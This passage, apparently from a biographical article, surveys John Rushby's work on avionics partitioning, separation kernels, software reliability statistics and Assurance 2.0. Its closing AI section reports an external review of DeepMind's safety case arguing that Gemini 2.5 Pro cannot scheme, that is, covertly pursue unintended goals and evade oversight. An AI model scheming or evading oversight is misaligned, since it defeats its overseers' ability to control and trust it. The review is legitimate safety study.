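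An alternative is to add checks to the programs themselves, which reportedly increases running time by about 4%. A bit flip after a check could still produce a bad address, but Rushby calculated that this adds little risk. Let p be the probability that a flip hits a given program, and q the probability that a program hit this way damages another. With n other programs, the chance that one of them is hit and damages another is about npq, but only one in n of those cases will damage the program in question. Its total risk rises from p to about p + pq, regardless of n.

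Devices need protection as well. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected bus (a shared communication line) and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters. Rushby recommended assigning each shared device to a special partition that checks commands from the other partitions.

**Partitioning in time** ensures that each program gets the expected service at the expected time. In 1981 Rushby had accepted that a regime could keep the processor forever. With time partitioning, a timer returns control to the kernel when a partition's turn ends. The simplest schedule is fixed in advance and might give a partition 20 milliseconds in every 100.

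Even under a fixed schedule, one partition can lose time to another. If a device belonging to one partition interrupts while another is running, the kernel spends some of the running partition's time just recording the interrupt. Rushby therefore wanted partitions to poll their devices, or the kernel to block interrupts until the device's own partition was running. A partition also cannot stop and wait for another to reply, because the other may be faulty, so it has to leave a request and carry on.

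Dynamic schedules, which choose the next task while the system runs, are more flexible but harder to guarantee. The kernel can limit each partition to a quota, but a faulty partition could use up its quota in thousands of tiny bursts, and the switching would slow down the other partitions. Rushby proposed counting the time each switch takes against the quota of the partition that caused it.

On a bus joining several computers, the worst fault is a "babbling idiot", a processor that transmits constantly and shuts out the rest. To prevent this, a separate guardian must control the processor's access to the bus. If all transmissions follow a timetable, the guardian needs only a copy of the timetable and an independent clock. If processors transmit in response to events, the guardian cannot distinguish a legitimate message from babble without repeating the processor's computation. Rushby considered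 timetables the better fit for partitioned systems. Timetables depend on clock synchronization, a problem he had studied with EHDM.

### Assurance and certification

Rushby wanted formal models of partitioning because computers behave discontinuously, so success in one test is weak evidence of success in a similar, untested case. He found that the security models, though an obvious starting point, did not fit partitioning well enough to use directly.

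Two isolated programs might use the same scratch memory in turn, each starting afresh and assuming nothing about the contents. This is unacceptable in a secure system, because the second program could read what the first left behind, but harmless in a partitioned aircraft system, because a working program will not read those leftovers. Timing channels are a bigger problem in aircraft. Security engineers often tolerate a slow one or add random delays to obscure it, but in an aircraft any such channel means that one program can disturb another's timing, and random delays make matters worse. Noninterference also cannot distinguish domain A sending domain B a legitimate message from A corrupting B's private data, unless the model treats the message buffer as a third domain.

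The report gives requirements and design advice but no method of proof, and it ends by calling for a mathematical framework. Some formal work already existed. In *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA, DiVito (1998) borrowed techniques from computer security, stated the requirements in PVS and tried them on three designs abstracted from real systems.

The FAA issued Rushby's report under its own number as well as NASA's. In *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides for developers and certifiers, Rushby notes that CAST-2, a paper by certification authorities, refers to the report. This shows that regulators knew of the report, but not that they based a rule on it. CAST-2 also allows a looser standard than Rushby's. A component is "strictly protected" from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, but "safely protected" as long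 as its safety properties are unaffected. In the slides, Rushby describes assurance for space partitioning in a minimal kernel as fairly straightforward, and leaves complex operating systems and dynamic scheduling as open questions.

### MILS and verified kernels

Kernels built for integrated avionics helped to revive the separation kernel in security. By the late 1990s they were available commercially, and faster hardware was making it practical to switch between partitions tens of thousands of times a second. Many military users also needed several levels of classified information on one machine with little interaction between the levels, a requirement known as Multiple Independent Levels of Security, or MILS.

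*The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008), which Rushby co-wrote, traces the MILS approach to his 1981 proposal. The paper won the best-in-conference award at that year's Digital Avionics Systems Conference. The MILS approach divides design into two steps. Designers first draw the system as separate components and channels, keeping the parts that need trust as few and simple as possible. They then decide which components will share hardware, relying on separation kernels and similar products to make the sharing undetectable. Designs of this kind were proposed or under development for the F-35 fighter and the Zumwalt-class destroyer.

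The larger aim was a market for components whose security evaluations buyers could combine without re-examining the whole system. The 2008 paper calls this "a bold idea" and notes that regulators did not certify integrated avionics that way.

There was also a theoretical obstacle, which Rushby had described in 1999. A system might show a low-level user odd or even numbers at random until a high-level user enters a number, and then show numbers that are odd or even to match the high-level user's last entry. The low-level user could see odd or even numbers whether or not the high-level user had entered anything, so the system satisfies most definitions of noninterference for systems with random behaviour. But if it is connected to a component that enters only even numbers, the low-level user sees only even numbers instead of a random mix.

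Progress on the kernels themselves was more definite. Eggert and van der Meyden cite several large projects that verified intransitive noninterference for separation kernels. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which is small, general-purpose and developed in Australia. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a little assembly code were correct. This is very close to the complete proof Rushby had once hoped to carry out for the SUE, and seL4 is a much more capable kernel.

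The result applies only when seL4 runs partitions on a fixed schedule, with direct memory access disabled and no device interrupts except the timer's. Similar restrictions appear in the SUE and in the 1999 report. The proof does not cover timing channels, so it establishes separation in space but does not meet Rushby's requirements for aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. While the investigations were under way, Rushby argued on a page about assurance on SRI International's website that the many people who blamed software were wrong.

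The MAX has large engines mounted well forward of the wing. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, the engine casings produce lift that helps raise the nose, so a pilot flying by hand needs less pull on the control column. Certification rules forbid this reduction in force, so Boeing added MCAS, a function that moves the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. At first MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended it to gentler manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition, which left it dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor. In both crashes a false reading apparently made MCAS force the nose down soon after takeoff.

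Rushby wrote that, "as far as we know", the software did what its requirements specified. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, deals with whether software correctly implements its requirements. Rushby placed the faults under ARP 4754A, the guideline for developing complex aircraft systems, which covers how designers arrive at those requirements. Partitioning would not have helped either, because it blocks unintended paths and the false reading reached MCAS by the path its designers had chosen.

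The official findings largely support him on MCAS. In its October 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee criticised the reliance on one sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the lack of guidance on MCAS in the manuals. In 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor data.

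But the Indonesian report also lists a software fault. The MAX was required to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that the display software did so only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The investigators counted the missing alert as a contributing factor because the alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor before the fatal flight. The fault weakens Rushby's broader statement that Boeing's failures "did not concern software", although it did not cause MCAS to act.

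His claim that software has caused no airliner crashes also depends on how he separates software faults from systems faults. If every mistake in the requirements counts as a systems fault, software that meets its requirements can bring down an aircraft without the crash counting as a failure of software assurance. The distinction is still useful to engineers, because better checking of the MCAS code against its requirements would not have revealed the danger.

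Rushby did accept that software bore some responsibility, because without it Boeing could not have considered such a complicated modification of a 60-year-old design. Software lets developers build systems whose hazards they do not fully understand. He suggested that tools like those used to check software might help the designers of whole systems get their requirements right. One example is the model checker, which searches a design's possible behaviours for errors.

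## Work with Littlewood and Bloomfield, and the present role

Rushby is confident in airliner software, but regulators approve it before an aircraft type enters service, when nobody can have tested it long enough to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Rushby worked with Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield, two specialists at City University in London, on what could justify that approval.

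Littlewood applies probability and statistics to software reliability. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) contains the first version of an analysis that they published in full in 2012. Bloomfield started by working on nuclear protection systems for Britain's state electricity company and co-founded Adelard, a safety consultancy that is now part of NCC Group. He and Rushby took part in a research project on dependability from 2001 to 2007. In 2020 they began publishing joint papers on a method called Assurance 2.0.

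### Two channels, one possibly perfect

The work with Littlewood grew out of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England whose protection system Littlewood had helped to assess in the early 1990s. Two separate channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs shutting down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

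Experiments have shown that assessors cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, they cannot claim that both will fail together on only one in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones, so a failure of channel A makes a failure of channel B more likely. To correct the product, an assessor would need to know how closely the difficult demands for one channel match those for the other.

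Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by asking something different about channel B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever cause the failure in question. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. Then

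P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Multiplying is valid here because imperfection is a property of B's whole design, not of any one demand. Once p is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The calculation therefore does not assume that the two channels fail independently.

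The probability of perfection, 1 − q, is an assessor's degree of belief that B contains no such fault. It is not the probability that B meets its written specification. A machine-checked proof, such as one done in PVS, is good evidence that q is small, but the assessor must also allow for mistakes in the specification and the tools.

In practice nobody knows p and q, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the plant well, so that p = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, or badly, so that p = 0.0019 and q = 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is about 0.000018, nearly double the product of the averages.

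Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and to assume that such a fault makes the system certain to fail. If C absorbs all the linked doubt, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q are now the assessor's averages for the remaining cases. They suggest 0.00001 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. That doubles the earlier result to about one failure in 50,000 demands. It also sets a floor. Better engineering might bring p and q down to 0.0001 each, and their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay near one in 100,000.

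Littlewood and Rushby suggested that this floor means either that claims of extremely high reliability deserve suspicion or that their way of handling linked doubts is too crude for such systems. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, another researcher at City, found an alternative that doesn't assume independence. With it, an assessor who is 95% sure that p is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that q is below 0.0001 can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The remaining 15% doubt is a lot for a nuclear reactor. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues still treat the linked beliefs as an unsolved problem.

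The 2012 paper also covers aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex program and raises an alarm. How well this works depends heavily on what is monitored. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers generated correct commands but could not transmit them. An independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer disregarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that a monitor should check safety claims about the whole system, such as the minimum fuel in each tank, because a monitor that checks only the requirements for individual programs will miss mistakes in those requirements.

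### How certification might work

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) applies the idea of perfection to aircraft software in general. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at Level D. Nobody expects the extra work to find faults, and finding one would cast doubt on the whole development process. Rushby and his co-authors think the purpose of the extra work is to increase confidence that the software has no faults.

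Let P be that confidence, expressed as a probability, and let f be the probability of failure on each demand if the software does have a fault. The probability of surviving n demands, such as flights, is

P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If P is 0.9, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 90%, however long the lifetime is.

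This might technically meet the rule that catastrophic failures be "not anticipated" during the life of an aircraft type, but passengers would hardly accept it if the other 10% meant software that failed on one flight in 100. So regulators also need evidence that f is small, which has to come from failure-free tests or flights.

The usual way to use such evidence is Bayesian inference, which requires an initial probability for every possible value of f. Nobody has the data to supply these. Experts could guess, but people judge probabilities well only when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that an assessor can do without the guess by using the worst possible case. After m demands without failure, the chance of surviving k more is

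[P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^(m+k)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^m].

If f is close to 1, a faulty system would already have failed, so a system with m successes almost certainly has no fault. If f is close to 0, a fault would rarely cause a failure. The prediction is lowest at a value in between, which can be calculated from P, m and k. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no other set of initial beliefs with the same P gives a lower prediction.

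With P = 0.9 and k = 10m, the worst value of f is about one failure in 4m demands, and the chance of surviving all 10m demands is still about 93%. Rushby writes on SRI International's website that with 90% prior confidence, m failure-free demands give reasonable confidence in another 10m, but without it "we can barely expect another m". In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the chance of surviving another m demands without prior confidence at about 50%. On that basis, testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

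A tenfold gain would still be far too little if regulators had to approve the whole life of a fleet at once, because an aircraft type may make a billion flights and perhaps 1,000 test flights precede certification. But at first regulators need confidence only in a few aircraft for a few months. Experience from those months then helps justify a longer period with a larger fleet, and about six tenfold steps lead from 1,000 flights to a billion. Rushby calls this "bootstrapping" and credits the result to Strigini, Povyakalo and their colleague Peter Bishop. He considers it "the best explanation we have for how assurance actually works".

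Proceeding in stages limits how many people fly while there is little evidence and gives regulators a chance to stop. It does not improve the odds on the first day, when the guaranteed chance of a whole fleet lifetime without failure is still only about 90%.

The weak point is P, and Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to justify it. A company might show that its earlier products, made by the same process, had no faults. Or it might combine the number of faults expected before verification with the share that verification is known to catch. They point out that both arguments need facts that nobody can know, since a product that has run for years without failure may still contain a fault. They suggest treating such products as having either no faults or a failure rate very close to zero. This keeps the mathematics usable but does not settle whether the next product resembles the previous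 ones.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment in which certifiers would imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives, and estimate how many might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should exclude. They would also count how many real systems had never failed in this way. They acknowledged weaknesses in both approaches. Two years earlier, Littlewood and Rushby had written that they had "little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

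The safety record of airliner software supports a high P, but less strongly than it appears to. Rushby's count of zero crashes excludes those caused by mistakes in requirements, such as the 737 MAX accidents, even though software with a fatal requirement is imperfect by his and Littlewood's definition.

### Assurance 2.0

DO-178C lists the evidence that developers must produce but does not explain why that evidence is enough. In *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, Rushby (2016) told an audience that "we don't really know why DO-178B worked", which makes it risky to change the guideline or to apply it to new kinds of system. An assurance case supplies this explanation through a structured argument, based on evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The nuclear and rail industries already used such cases.

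*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter kind of assurance case. In an ordinary one, many steps are inductive, so the supporting claims suggest the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a developer may list the hazards, show that the design eliminates each one, and conclude that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are.

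Many engineers consider this unrealistic, because nobody can be certain that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby responds by adding the claim "these are the only hazards", supported by records of how the developers searched for them. The step is then deductive, and any doubt is about a claim that reviewers can examine. He also argues that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step, because developers ought to have added anything they knew was missing and cannot tell how much an unknown omission matters.

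The list of hazards may still be as incomplete as before. Rushby's answer usefully makes doubt about the list easier to find, but a developer could satisfy the logic with a poorly supported claim. Much therefore depends on how carefully people judge the evidence, and Assurance 2.0 treats that judgment as a separate task.

Evidence has to do more than fit a claim. It must also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, for evidence e and claim c, is

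[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a program for judging test results is reliable, and the evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, a reliable judge and an unreliable one might both have done well on the old version. The measure is then about zero, and the evidence is worthless.

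Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers. They have reason to be cautious about numbers. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They got implausible results from every one by altering the original examples. Rushby thinks the methods failed because they treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored its reasoning.

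The third element is an active search for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. People building a case for a system tend to notice what supports it, so they can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. They must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record the doubt and explain why they accept it. The work is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

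Rushby warned in 2016 that assurance cases written for a single system were likely to be unreliable, because too few people would challenge them. He preferred rewriting standards and guidelines as assurance cases, which many experts could examine once. Assurance 2.0 adopts part of this idea by encouraging developers to build cases from reusable "theories", which are arguments, already checked by specialists, about particular methods.

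A set of software tools called Clarissa supports this work. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed it as part of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Clarissa can assemble parts of a case from a library of theories, check that the argument has a valid structure, and track defeaters. It can also use a large language model to translate claims into logic and then look for inconsistencies.

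SoS-VO's abstract of Bloomfield's talk *Assuring Transformative Technologies* describes a trial on a reactor protection system for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission wanted to know whether strong enough assurance could make a second, different channel unnecessary. That would go further than Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, which still pairs a possibly perfect channel with another.

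Automation could also undermine the purpose of a case. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that tools can produce coherent documents faster than people can understand them. He proposes that each decision-maker should state what they understand, so that others can challenge it.

### Artificial intelligence

Rushby uses bootstrapping to judge self-driving cars. He accepts that they need not be as safe as airliners, and suggests a target of five fatal accidents per billion miles, about half the American rate for human drivers. But developers have relied mainly on driving or simulating huge distances, with little prior assurance of the learned components. Without that assurance, a given number of miles justifies confidence in only about the same number of further miles.

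On SRI International's website, Rushby proposed dividing a self-driving car into two parts. Learned components would build a model of the surroundings, and conventional software would choose actions from the model. Engineers could verify the conventional software in the usual way and test the learned components by comparing their model with a simulated world whose contents were known. He called the idea "highly speculative".

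In later papers, Rushby and Bloomfield are less optimistic about machine-learned components. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) extends the argument to large language models and artificial general intelligence. It argues that designers need to understand critical components almost completely, which is infeasible for learned ones, so they should rely on learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) urges engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

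Others have continued the statistical work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues have turned bootstrapping into a formal method for deploying autonomous vehicles in stages.

Assurance 2.0 has also been tried on a frontier AI model. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and that tests had shown Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that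 the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also looked for defeaters to the claim about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both accidents weaken the premise that oversight reliably prevents severe harm, though neither shows that a scheming model could evade oversight.

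Weighing the evidence worked less well. The two reviewers who tried it found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but "the outputs were not directly useful". Bloomfield's university is among the reviewers' affiliations, so the review is not a fully independent test of Assurance 2.0.

### Award and present position

Rushby received the 2011 Harlan D. Mills Award, which recognises work that applies sound theory to software engineering. Littlewood had received it four years earlier. The IEEE Computer Society's *Harlan D. Mills Award* page cites Rushby's "seminal contributions to computer security, fault tolerance, and formal methods" and "practical and fundamental contributions to Software & Hardware Reliability".

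The society's profile of Rushby still lists him as a program director. It probably dates from around the time of the award, since it describes his part in a National Research Council study as recent, and that study reported in 2007. His home page gives his position as Distinguished Senior Scientist and SRI Fellow in the Formal Methods and Dependable Systems Program. The page is undated, but he was still active in 2026, when he added the DeepMind review to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* page on SRI's website.
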